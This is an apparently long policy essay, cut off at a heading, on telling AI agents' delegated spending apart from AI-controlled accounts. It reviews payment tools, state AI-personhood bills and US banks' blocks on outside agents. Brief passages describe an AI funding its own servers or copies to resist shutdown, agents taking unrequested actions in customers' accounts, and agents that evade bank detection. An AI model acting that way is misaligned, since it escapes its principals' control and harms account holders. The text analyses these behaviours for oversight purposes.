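# Telling spending that people delegate to AI agents apart from accounts that AI systems control

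## How AI agents come to spend money, and five accounts to test a rule on

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks with several steps without a person directing each step. Some agents can pay for things. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that its actions bind. Delegated spending is spending by an agent within authority that its principal gave and can take back. An AI-controlled account is a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet whose use an AI system decides in practice, with no person directing the system or able and ready to stop it. Some people want the law to ban AI-controlled accounts but leave shoppers and firms free to delegate spending. However, delegated spending and AI-controlled accounts can look alike from outside, and a workable ban may amount only to a liable-principal requirement, which is a rule that every account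 an AI system can use must have an identified person or organisation that answers for it.

An ordinary program does a job that a programmer has spelled out. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that a program joined to a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, can look up what it needs and finish a task without step-by-step instructions. A chatbot helps to word an email, whereas an agent can in theory read the incoming message, work out a reply and send it. Muse, which Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, which is most of what online shopping requires.

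Delegated buying grew very fast in 2026 but is still small. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026), which covers the network of online shops that the fraud-prevention company Forter tracks, reports that orders placed by agents between November 26 and 30 were at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, with an average order of $218. Forter gives no count of orders, so the 2025 level may have been close to zero. The payments company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to New York Times figures cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). That is about one dollar for every two thousand of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping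 task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction.

### How an agent gets access to money

The crudest way to let an agent spend money is to give it a password. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, following a report by Axios in October 2026, describes customers of large US banks who gave their usernames and passwords to agents the banks had never vetted. An agent with a shared login can in principle do whatever the customer can do on the bank's website. Only its instructions limit it, and they are not always enough. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) recounts that sources at several banks told reporters that agents had taken actions their users had not asked for.

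A limited payment token gives the agent far less. Link, a digital wallet that Stripe runs, has a version for agents. The agent finds the item, goes to the checkout and sends Link a spend request, which Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* defines as a request for a specific amount at a specific seller. The user approves it with a passkey, a fingerprint or a face scan. Link does not accept a password at this step, to make sure that a human is approving. It then gives the agent either a single-use card number or a token, either of which it can restrict by amount, currency and merchant. The agent never sees the user's real card. At the launch, Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* announced that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without further approval, which would give the same wallet a standing budget.

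Businesses can also use Stripe's *Issuing for agents* to create a virtual card for each agent and limit how much it can spend, how often and at what kinds of business. The documentation's sample settings cap a card at $1,000 a month and $100 a payment. The firm receives a request to approve or decline each attempted purchase, and by default it has two seconds to respond before the card's standing rules apply. Hardly anyone could read and judge a request in that time, so in practice another program answers. The documentation also suggests having agents watch for odd charges, freeze cards and ask for bigger budgets, and a firm can remove the limits for agents it trusts. A firm could therefore have software spend its money, approve the spending and audit the result, all on a card that belongs to the firm.

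Cryptocurrency needs neither a card nor a bank login. Anyone with a wallet's secret key can sign payments from it, and a program can store a key as easily as a person. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agents' commerce, cites OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, as a case in which the language model controls the key directly or has authority to sign. It also describes x402, a payment method that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started. An agent asks a server for something that costs money, such as data or computing time. The server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and instructions that a program can read. The agent then pays and repeats the request. The buyer needs no existing billing relationship with the seller, and no person has to authorise the payment.

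### What identity checks establish

Federal regulations in the United States require banks to carry out "know your customer" checks, the steps a bank or exchange takes to establish who its customer is. A bank's procedures must let it form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

The word "customer" is narrower here than in ordinary speech. The FFIEC, a council of US bank supervisors, reproduces a definition of a customer as "a person that opens a new account". The definition excludes someone who already has an account at the bank, if the bank reasonably believes it knows who that person is. The check therefore covers the person who opens an account, but not whoever later decides the payments. When an individual opens an account for a minor, or for an entity that is not a legal person,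 such as a civic club, that individual is the customer. A program is not a legal person either, so someone who opened an account for one would presumably be the customer too, and the bank would check that person's documents and find them in order.

Identity checks are only one part of a bank's anti-money-laundering programme, according to guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. The programme must also meet other requirements, such as reporting suspicious activity. For a company, a bank also has to identify the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. The bank has to understand what the account is for and keep that information up to date. Even so, Lazard, Favaedi and Gerken (2026), in *Crypto Asset Wallet Due Diligence in the Era of AI*, see a gap between verifying a customer and knowing "who or what initiates account activity". They warn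 that a bank can have a valid customer file and still not understand how the account will operate. They advise banks to ask whether a customer uses AI tools, what those tools may do, who configures them and whether a human can override them. These questions should help with honest customers, but a customer who is hiding something can lie.

### Title, control and liability

Zhang and Xu (2026) observe in *Delegation Rights* that for much of the internet's history, the person who held an account also operated it, so nobody needed to ask who was operating it. They write about digital platforms in general, but the point applies especially to money. A woman who buys lunch with her own card owns the money, decides to spend it and bears the loss if the lunch is bad. Companies separated these roles long ago. The company owns the money and answers for its debts, while a treasurer decides on payments.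 But the treasurer is a person, whom the company can dismiss and a court can question. Software can take over the treasurer's decisions, but that does not make it a person who can be sued.

Link's terms show how this works in a consumer product. The money belongs to the user, who is responsible for every purchase the agent makes, even if the agent accidentally buys something other than the product it first showed. But when an agent buys the wrong thing, Link refers the user to the agent's provider, saying that the provider's platform, not Link, made the shopping decision.

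Even so, the arrangement is not an AI-controlled account. Zhang and Xu define delegation by four conditions that a shopper with Link can meet: the user can revoke the authority, the agent can do only what the user was already entitled to do, the agent represents the user without becoming a new owner, and delegation changes only how a right is exercised, not who holds it. Revocation matters most for a rule about money, because a person who can cut off an agent's funds still has a kind of control, even after letting the agent choose what to buy.

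### Why some people want a rule

What an AI system can do depends partly on the computers, tools and permissions that people give it. A system with its own money could buy these on the open market without anyone choosing to provide them. It could rent computing power, perhaps to run more copies of itself, subscribe to services, and hire people for work that needs a body or a signature. Part of the infrastructure already exists. According to Mao and colleagues, x402 lets agents pay for computing resources without human authorisation. This matters even if the system has no hostile aims. If a program kept paying for its own servers after its task had lost its point, people would find it hard to shut down by withdrawing support.

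An agent with a company card can also rent a server, but the company chose the budget and can cancel the card. The worry is less about software spending money than about software having money that nobody can take away. A rule that banned all payments by software would therefore mostly affect people no one is worried about.

### Five accounts

Five invented accounts, most of them close to arrangements that already exist, serve as test cases for any proposed rule.

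| Account | Who holds title | Who or what decides payments | Who answers for losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A shopper approves every basket that an agent fills | The shopper | The shopper, on the agent's proposal | The shopper |
| 2. A shopper lets an agent buy groceries for up to $200 a week | The shopper | The agent, within the limit | The shopper |
| 3. The owner of a one-person firm lets an agent run a $50,000 account and reads a monthly summary | The owner or the firm | The agent | The owner or the firm |
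| 4. A man paid $300 a month opened an account and handed over the login | The man, on paper | An AI system | The man, on paper |
| 5. A self-held wallet whose key only a running program has | Unclear | The program | Nobody identified |

Account 1 is probably the most common today. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that when Muse reached Britain in November 2026, Meta said each purchase needs a separate approval, even if the shopper has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the week before Cyber Monday, so if Meta applies the same rule in other countries, a person approved at least half of those orders one by one. Shoppers seem to prefer this. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 US consumers in January 2026 and found that no more than 11% would, like the shopper with account 2, let AI make the purchase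 decision, even for cheap things such as household supplies.

Mao and colleagues sort financial agents into four levels of autonomy. At level 0 the agent only advises. Account 1 is near this level, because a person confirms every purchase. At level 1 the agent makes approved types of payment within strict limits and people handle the exceptions, as with the groceries. At level 2 the agent makes a broad range of payments and people review them periodically, as the owner of account 3 does. At level 3 people set only goals and constraints. Account 5 is at this level or beyond it, because there may be nobody left to set the goals.

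The scale measures how closely anyone supervises the payments, but gives little information about whose money is at stake or who could stop the agent. It does show why people who agree about the other four accounts may well disagree about account 3. The shopper with account 2 can lose $200 within the week, while the firm's owner could lose all $50,000 between monthly summaries. The owner gave the authority and can take it back, which makes this delegated spending, but someone who looks once a month is only loosely "ready to stop it".

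The man in account 4 is a nominal owner, a person named as the owner of an account who does not control it. The law calls a nominal owner a straw man if he opens an account for a hidden party while claiming to act for himself. The example does not specify who or what pays the man. Account 5, a self-held wallet, does not have even a nominal owner. A self-held wallet is a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by whoever has its secret key, with no bank or exchange in between. If the program generated the key itself and nobody copied it, the person who started the program may be able to switch off the machine but cannot move the money.

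Suppose accounts 2, 3 and 4 are at the same bank and each customer has given an AI system the login. The bank's file on each account contains the verified identity of a real person. If the firm in account 3 is a company, its file also names that person as the beneficial owner. The login records show the right username and password. The payment records show dates, amounts and payees. They don't show what anyone authorised unless the payment comes with a mandate, which is a digitally signed record of what the user has allowed the agent to buy. The shops may know little more. In the week of November 23, 80% of the agent orders that Forter counted went through the shops' ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a human shopper would.

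Banks can sometimes detect software using an account, and CBS News reports that large US banks have found agents in their customers' accounts. But this kind of alert would go off for all three accounts. The amounts spent may not distinguish them either, because the AI system behind account 4 could spend at the pace of a household or a small firm. To tell them apart, the bank would have to learn whether the person named in the file would notice a bad payment, and whether that person is free and willing to change the password.

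## Choosing what the rule forbids: ownership, control or the lack of a responsible person

Anyone who drafts a rule against AI-controlled accounts has to decide what exactly to make illegal. The rule could stop AI systems from owning money, stop people from letting AI systems decide how money is used, or stop accounts from running with no responsible person behind them. Reduced to a sentence each, the three rules might read:

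- Title clause: "No AI system may own money or hold title to an account or wallet."
- Control clause: "No one may let an AI system decide how the money in an account is used, unless a person directs the system or is able and ready to stop it."
- Responsible-person clause: "No one may give an AI system the use of an account unless an identified person or organisation answers for what it does with the money."

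The five accounts fare differently under each.

| Account | Title clause | Control clause | Responsible-person clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Shopper approves every basket | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2. Agent buys groceries for up to $200 a week | Allowed | Allowed, because the shopper can cut the agent off | Allowed |
| 3. Agent runs a firm's $50,000 account, owner reads a monthly summary | Allowed | Open to dispute | Allowed |
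| 4. Man paid $300 a month has handed over the login | Allowed, because the man holds title | Forbidden, unless a hidden person directs the system | Allowed on paper |
| 5. Only a running program has the wallet's key | No practical effect | Forbidden, though there may be nobody to punish | Forbidden |

The title clause changes nothing in practice. A program is not a legal person, so it does not own the money in any of these accounts. The program in account 5 keeps its key whether or not it is legally an owner. The clause is at most a precaution against proposals to let AI systems own property.

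The responsible-person clause is the statutory version of the liable-principal requirement. It forbids account 5 but doesn't readily cover account 4, because the bank knows who the man is and he is responsible for the account. People who lost money could sue him, though someone who rents out his name for $300 a month probably can't pay them. Only the control clause forbids his arrangement, because it depends on who decides the payments, not on whose name the bank has on file. If a hidden person is directing the AI system, the man is an ordinary straw man for that person and the AI system's role is incidental.

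The control clause is also the hardest to draft. It needs the exception at the end because it would otherwise ban the $200 grocery budget. But the exception means somebody has to decide cases like account 3, which requires legal criteria for control. A bank can avoid the problem by refusing all outside agents, but then the shoppers can't use theirs either.

### Ohio's House Bill 469

US state lawmakers have mostly written bans on AI ownership, sometimes adding parts of the other two approaches. A detailed example is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025. The bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient", deny them legal personhood and bar them from marrying. Claggett's larger aim is to have courts hold a human responsible and "not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in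 Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025).

Under part (A) of section 1357.05, Ohio would not recognise AI systems as legal entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property, which includes financial accounts and digital assets. Despite the word "controlling", part (A) is only about what the law recognises. The firm with account 3 never asks a court or a bank to recognise its agent. The agent has the login, so it can make payments without any legal right to the account.

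Part (A) also creates no offence. It does not order the firm to take the login back, and the bill contains no fine or prison term for letting an AI system run an account. Three other sections void a marriage to an AI system, the appointment of one as a company officer, and an attempt to hold one liable. Section 1357.05 voids nothing, so if a bank did open an account in an agent's name, the bill would not cancel it.

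Part (B) would instead settle whose account it was. It attributes assets that an AI system generates or manages, or that are "otherwise associated with" it, to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". This is an attribution rule, which treats whatever an AI system does or holds as done or held by a particular person. The apparent ban therefore works as a way to identify an owner. An AI system could keep running the account, but the law would treat the money as that person's.

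For the first three accounts, part (B) should give the same answer as ordinary property law, which is that the customer owns the money. It could make more difference for account 4, where someone who had lost money could argue that the account belongs to whoever operates the AI system and not to the man who signed the forms. But they would have to find the operator first, and the bill doesn't require any agency to look. For account 5, part (B) would give the wallet an owner who might be unable to open it.

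### Development, deployment or operation

The three words in part (B) can refer to three different people. Suppose a student writes a trading agent and gives it away online, and a company in Cleveland offers it to the public through its website. A customer gives the agent $1,000, tells it to make more, and forgets about it. The student developed the agent, the company deployed it and the customer operates it, at least until she forgets about it. A year later, each of them could claim to be "the person responsible" if the agent has $10,000, or say the other two are responsible if it has run up a $10,000 bill for servers.

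The bill does not rank the three. It defines "developer" and "manufacturer" but not deployment or operation. A court would probably give the $10,000 to the customer because the money was originally hers, but it would rely on ordinary property law rather than part (B). The rule is least certain in cases like account 5, where no earlier owner's claim settles the matter and people would most need the rule.

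The definition of "owner" makes this harder. In the bill, the word refers to the owner of an AI system, not of an account, and covers anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" the system. A shopping agent could therefore have at least three owners: the company that trained the model, the company that built the app and the shopper. Section 1357.06(A) places responsibility for harm on the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI", while 1357.06(B) makes developers liable only for defects or negligence. A company that creates a system is both its developer and one of its owners. The words "directed or employed" probably keep it out of part (A), but a careful drafter would make that explicit so that a court doesn't have to decide it.

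The definition of "AI" is just as broad. It covers "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning or problem solving, and of producing outputs by almost any computational method, including fixed rules. Ohio Capital Journal reported that Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, told lawmakers that spellcheck and GPS navigation would fit. This breadth does little harm in the property section, because nobody wants such tools to own bank accounts. It could do serious harm in a control clause, where it would probably cover the programs that trade shares for investment funds, and perhaps the software a company uses to pay its suppliers on time. Claggett promised to tighten the definition.

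Section 1357.07 is the closest thing in the bill to a control clause. It requires owners to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over any AI system that could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare, property or public safety, a description that must cover any agent with access to money. Failure to supervise such a system may count as negligence. The owner of account 3, who checks it only once a month, may well be in breach. But negligence has legal consequences only if somebody sues, and no outsider has a reason to sue if the agent wastes only the firm's own $50,000.

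### Company officers and empty companies

Companies usually give control of their money to officers, and Ohio's proposed section 1357.04 would stop AI systems from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role". The sponsors of a personhood bill in Tennessee raised a similar concern, citing companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026).

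A firm can easily comply by giving its agent the treasurer's work without the title. But a court might still decide that the agent in account 3 serves in a "similar role", which would void its appointment. The bill does not specify what would then happen to payments the agent had already made, including those to suppliers who had sold the firm goods in good faith.

A further way round the bill runs through company law. The bill counts any entity with legal personhood as a "person", so the person to whom part (B) attributes an account can be a company with $100 to its name. Shareholders do not normally answer for their company's debts. Courts sometimes make them answer anyway, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, and section 1357.11 deals with when this can happen. Parent companies, controlling entities and "key stakeholders" have no liability under this doctrine for violations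 of the bill unless the person suing them proves one of the following:

- someone deliberately gave an AI-related company too little money, to avoid paying damages
- someone used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability for harm that an AI system caused
- the parent, controlling entity or stakeholder directly controlled decisions about the AI system while using layers of companies as a shield.

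That wording protects the people behind a company by default, and the victim has to prove facts that are mostly in the company's files. A responsible-person clause would have the same weakness unless it also required the responsible person to have some money, because a company with no money is still an identified organisation.

The bill has not advanced for a year. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three hearings before the Technology and Innovation Committee, the last on November 13, 2025, and no vote. Claggett, who introduced the bill, chairs the committee, according to Pluribus News' *States want to clarify*, so opposition from the chair can't be the reason. On November 9, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that the outlook for AI bills of any kind in the state was poor. The bill belongs to the 2025–2026 session,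 so Claggett would presumably have to introduce it again in 2027.

### Missouri moves towards control and back

The Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 859*, from Senator Mike Moon, is nearly identical to the Ohio bill, but two differences matter for accounts. First, Missouri's version attributes assets to the "human individuals or legally recognized organizations" responsible for development, deployment or operation. The plural would let a court divide an account among several of them, although the bill gives no guidance on the shares. Second, the Ohio bill shields the people behind a company unless a victim proves one of the three grounds, while SB 859 starts by providing that courts "may pierce the corporate veil" if an AI system causes significant harm and one of much the same grounds applies. The last action recorded in Legilist's *SB 859* is a committee hearing on March 4, 2026.

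Senator Joe Nicola's SB 1012 got further. Nicola started with a bill on AI in political advertising and then added the non-sentience text from another proposal, according to Government Technology's *Missouri Lawmakers Consider Limits to AI Identity, Deepfakes*. The Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012* keeps the same property clause but improves on SB 859 in several ways. To count as AI, software must also make inferences or decisions autonomously and materially influence real-world decisions or actions that affect people, property or rights. That should exclude spellcheck but still cover shopping agents. The substitute also defines an "operator" as whoever uses, runs, controls or supervises an AI system "in practice". That term would have been a good way to pick one person out of the three, but the property clause doesn't use it.

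The substitute also contains the closest thing to a control clause in any of these bills. It bars AI systems from having "final decision-making authority over matters requiring fiduciary judgment", such as "approval of material transactions". A fiduciary is someone who must put another's interests first, as a company's directors must. The wording allows the grocery agent, which holds no position in a company and buys nothing important. The agent in account 3 would break the rule, at least when it makes a payment large enough to matter to a firm with $50,000. The owner could fix this by approving large payments personally. The line is sensible, but "material" would need a number before a small business could follow it, and the only stated consequence is again that the AI system's appointment is void.

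The version that the Senate settled on at the end of April, described in the Missouri Committee on Legislative Research's *Fiscal Note* (2026), did not keep this line. It barred AI systems from being chief executives, directors or the like, where "final authority resides", but the description does not mention material transactions. The property clause now covered "owning title to property", with no mention of control. Nothing in the act was to create or expand civil liability. As the bill gained support, it seems to have narrowed from a partial control clause to a title clause with an attribution rule.

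The bill had stalled earlier, in late March, because senators feared that President Trump, who had issued an executive order against burdensome state AI laws, would withhold nearly $900 million in rural broadband funds, according to Missouri Independent's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026). Nicola negotiated with the White House and said it was now neutral, MOScout's *Daily Update* reported. FastDemocracy's record of the bill's progress, *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence*, shows that the Senate passed it on May 6, 2026 and that the House Emerging Issues Committee voted it down on May 12. The committee's vote was unanimous, the Columbia Missourian reported.

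The property clause was probably not why SB 1012 failed. The bill had picked up rules on chatbots, political advertisements and licensed professionals, and its opponents complained about unrelated mandates and drafting errors. The same committee voted 10 to 0 for a House bill with nearly the same clause, which the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769* summarises, and nobody spoke against that bill at its hearing. The House bill replaced "owner" with "deployer", which removes one of Ohio's confusions, but it too attributed assets to whoever was responsible for "development, deployment, or operation". The House bill lapsed when the legislature adjourned, according to the tracking site Ungovr.

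### What the industry objected to

NetChoice, a trade association that campaigns for free enterprise online, sent the House committee the fullest objections. In *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, Bos (2026) argued that the definitions of "developer" and "owner" exposed companies to unlimited liability for harm they could not foresee. Anyone who "substantially modifies, fine-tunes, retrains, or materially alters" a system would become its developer, so a company that fixed a security flaw might be held responsible for everything the system did afterwards. Bos also objected to applying product liability law to AI systems, since they can behave in ways nobody programmed, and to the start date of August 28, 2026, which was less than four months away.

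The point about fixing flaws is a good one, because an attribution rule that points to developers gives them a reason to stop maintaining a system once other people are using it. The claim of unlimited liability is weaker, because the version before the House committee included the clause against creating or expanding civil liability and repeated it in the provision on products. But that clause makes it doubtful that the bill would have achieved much, since it mostly restated existing law if it made no one newly liable.

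Nicola told a Senate committee in February that "Missouri law will not allow anyone to say, 'It's the machine's fault,'" Government Technology reported. Under his bill, courts would decide case by case which person was liable. In Ohio, the trade group TechNet had called the liability provisions "an existential risk", and Claggett was more reassuring to developers. If the software works properly, he said, "we're not gonna blame them for somebody misusing their software".

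TechNet also argued that existing product liability law covers defective design. Scott disagreed, telling the same committee that product liability generally doesn't cover software because software isn't tangible property. Scott wanted an exemption for open-source developers, for whom the burden could be prohibitive. Developers like the student with the free trading agent can't see who uses their code or which accounts it runs, so an attribution rule that covered them would attribute money to them that they didn't know existed.

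None of this was about whether an AI system should own a bank account, and Bos's testimony does not mention the property clause. Companies start to resist when a bill might make them pay. A clause that bars AI systems from owning property costs them nothing, because they don't want their software to own anything.

### Laws that only deny personhood

Several states have passed shorter laws that do no more than deny AI systems personhood. Idaho passed the first in 2022. Its statute, reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood in one sentence to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". The sponsor had warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and robot brothels, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), an article in the Wake Forest Law Review. Legislators do not seem to have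 considered bank accounts. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023 and Utah did so in 2024, with a list that also includes plants and the weather.

Tennessee joined them in April 2026 with Public Chapter 781, which excludes AI, algorithms, programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code (FastDemocracy, *Statutes and Codification*). A similar bill from Oklahoma Representative Cody Maynard passed the House in March but stalled in the Senate, and Maynard may try again (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September that would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

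These laws are title clauses by implication, because something that is not a person can't own property. They would not change any of the five accounts. They also lack an attribution rule, so Idaho's statute establishes that the program in account 5 does not own the wallet but does not settle who does. Idaho's law also expressly preserves the legal status of companies that existed before July 2022. An AI system could get the benefits of ownership without personhood if it found a company willing to hold the account.

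Law professors disagree more about the urgency of these laws than about their substance. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Michael Froomkin of the University of Miami agreed that personhood for programs would be a mistake, because the people who build them might escape responsibility. But he thought it would help more to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, since the liability rules for each are very different. Sital Kalantry of Seattle University called it "very premature" to decide whether AI systems should have rights at all.

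### Whether the laws close the question too early

Tony Rost, who heads the organisation The Harder Problem, argues against these laws in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. He counts at least nine states that have passed or considered them and finds no expiry date or scientific review in any. Rost accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but he cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. When Claggett was asked how he could be sure that they never would, he replied that humans bear the image of God. Rost proposes that legislatures renew such laws every ten years, or review them if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed.

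Rost overstates when he writes that these laws close the question "permanently", since a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. But repealing a law takes effort, and the sponsors would lose little by adding a review date. Rost notes that a renewable law would still prevent companies from shifting blame onto software in the meantime. He also concedes that companies could use claims about an AI system's moral status to resist regulation, which is a reason not to leave the matter entirely open.

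A rule about money can avoid most of the dispute over whether AI systems are conscious. The law lets companies own property and stops young children from running bank accounts, so neither right depends simply on being conscious. A legislature can therefore deny AI systems title without declaring what they feel. Tennessee's definition does so in a few words, while Ohio's bill addresses the scientific question of consciousness even though its property section doesn't need an answer. A control clause needs the answer even less, because it restricts what people may let an AI system do with money. It would make equal sense whether or not the system was conscious, at least until someone proposed that a conscious system should keep its own wages.

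## Forbidding all outside agents: what large US banks did in autumn 2026

The simplest possible rule would forbid AI agents to handle money at all, so a legislature would not need to define control. Several of the largest US banks adopted something close to this as company policy in October 2026, a few weeks after Meta launched Muse. They were worried about losses to their customers and themselves, not about AI systems having their own money, but their policies are the largest trial of such a rule so far.

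### Who blocked what, and why

On October 13, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them, Hong reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026). Dimon said that admitting any agent that tried to connect was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan." The bank is building its own protective tools and will block outside agents until those tools are ready.

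Dimon's remark about "rogue agents" followed several incidents in which AI agents entered systems without permission, including a public Medicare statistics service. Hong also cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records. Agents can clearly do serious damage, but no bank customer had authorised these ones. The Axios report that customers' own agents had gone beyond their instructions is more relevant, though the evidence is thin. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) says Reuters could not immediately verify it.

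Citi has the most clear-cut policy. It bars outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or carrying out transactions on its digital platforms, Albu writes in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). Citi says it does this to safeguard accounts and information. Customers can still give read-only access to some open banking providers, which pass account data from a bank to other apps with the customer's permission.

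Bank of America gave a different reason, telling CNBC on October 14 that it was limiting agents' access to deposits until it had worked out who is ultimately liable for a payment that an AI system authorises. The bank believes that a human should approve money leaving an account. It is also working with agent providers to make sure customers can trace money that an agent has moved.

The broker Charles Schwab announced a block in the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) also lists Morgan Stanley among the firms blocking agents. Authorised services can still read balances. Muse, for example, connects to bank accounts through the company Plaid and can comment on a user's spending and investments, but it cannot move money.

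Anyone who wants to turn these policies into law should consider the banks' reasons, because different reasons support different rules. If the concern is poor security, a bank could admit agents that pass a test. If it is unsettled liability, a contract or statute could settle it, and the bank could lift its block. Only Bank of America's belief in human approval concerns who makes the decision, and it would allow an agent to propose any payment as long as a person approved it.

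### Routes that stayed open

The banks' policies keep agents out of their websites and apps, but agents can still spend customers' money. The shopper with account 1 can pay through Link, so the agent never logs in to the bank. The grocery agent in account 2 can also avoid logging in by using a limited card. Taken literally, Bank of America's principle would forbid the grocery purchases, since no person approves each basket, but the bank presented it as a limit on access to deposits.

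If its bank applied the same policy to business accounts, the firm in account 3 would have to stop its agent from logging in, but it could then move the $50,000 to a provider that issues cards for agents. The man in account 4 has already handed over his login, and the arrangement can continue until the bank notices. The policy doesn't apply to account 5 because that account has no bank.

The trial closed the most dangerous route, the shared password, and left safer ones open. This was sensible security, but agents could still spend money in several ways, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if they had none. A law that kept agents away from money would also have to ban their cards and payment tokens, which would end the approved purchases that most shoppers seem comfortable with. Card companies and shops would also have to recognise agents' orders, which is hard when they come through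 a shop's ordinary web pages.

### The deposits

Critics of the banks suspect a commercial motive. Many customers leave spare cash in accounts that pay little or nothing, and an agent could move it for them every night. Albu describes a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that AI assistants could sweep household cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%. At those rates, a customer with $10,000 in a checking account earns $10 a year and could earn at least $330 elsewhere.

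JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, which is 16% of their liabilities. Paying 3% on these balances would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined annual earnings. Apollo's economist also argued that losing cheap deposits would affect the wider financial system, because banks rely on them to fund lending.

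The $47 billion is close to a worst case, because it assumes that banks would have to pay 3% on every dollar. Much of the money is presumably spent on wages and rent within days, so it is hardly worth moving. Even a fifth of the $47 billion would be more than $9 billion a year.

There is decent evidence that the banks are concerned about losing deposits. According to Albu, lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building its own sweep, Smart Cash, so the bank apparently doesn't mind software moving idle cash if it owns the software. The blocks also make no exception for transfers to a customer's own savings account at another bank, which are usually less risky than payments to strangers but reduce the bank's deposits.

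Citi and Bank of America would have reason to worry about security and liability when outside software has customers' passwords, even if no deposits moved. But a bank that refuses an agent may be protecting its customer or its profit margin. A law that required all banks to refuse would protect both, partly at the expense of the customer who could have earned another $320.

### What the bank can see

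A JPMorgan spokesperson told Hong that the bank does not allow access "when we detect" an outside agent using a customer's credentials. Detection is the weak point because an agent that logs in with the right username and password has passed the same check as the customer. The bank also receives some information about the connection, such as its internet address and a user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or other program identifies itself. (The term predates AI agents and is unrelated to them.) But a program can put almost anything in the user-agent string.

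How much a bank can learn from the address depends on where the agent runs. If the agent's provider logs in from its own servers, the bank sees a connection from somewhere the customer has never been. But some agents run inside a browser on the customer's computer. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how this works in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The browser itself then requests the next page, so the shop or bank sees a request from the customer's usual machine and can at best guess from behaviour that software is directing it.

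An agent that identifies itself is therefore the easiest to block. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Meta, by contrast, is developing a protocol called Poppy with Sierra, which makes AI customer-service software. Poppy sets out how a personal agent identifies itself to a company and gets the customer's permission. But as long as a bank refuses all outside agents, developers who adopt Poppy for banking make their agent easier to block and gain nothing.

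A long-lasting block could thus leave banks knowing less about agents than if they admitted those that identify themselves. The banks may not intend the block to last. PYMNTS reports that Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers, which it would have little reason to do if it meant to keep agents out permanently. A statute imposing the same block would be slower to change than bank policy. It would also be least effective against account 4, because whoever pays a man $300 a month to use his name is unlikely to have the AI system identify itself.

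The number of agents a company detects is weak evidence of how many customers use them. PYMNTS reports that Schwab blocks Muse dozens of times a week, a tiny number for a broker with millions of customers. Perhaps few of them have tried to use Muse there, or perhaps Schwab notices only a few of those who do.

### How customers responded

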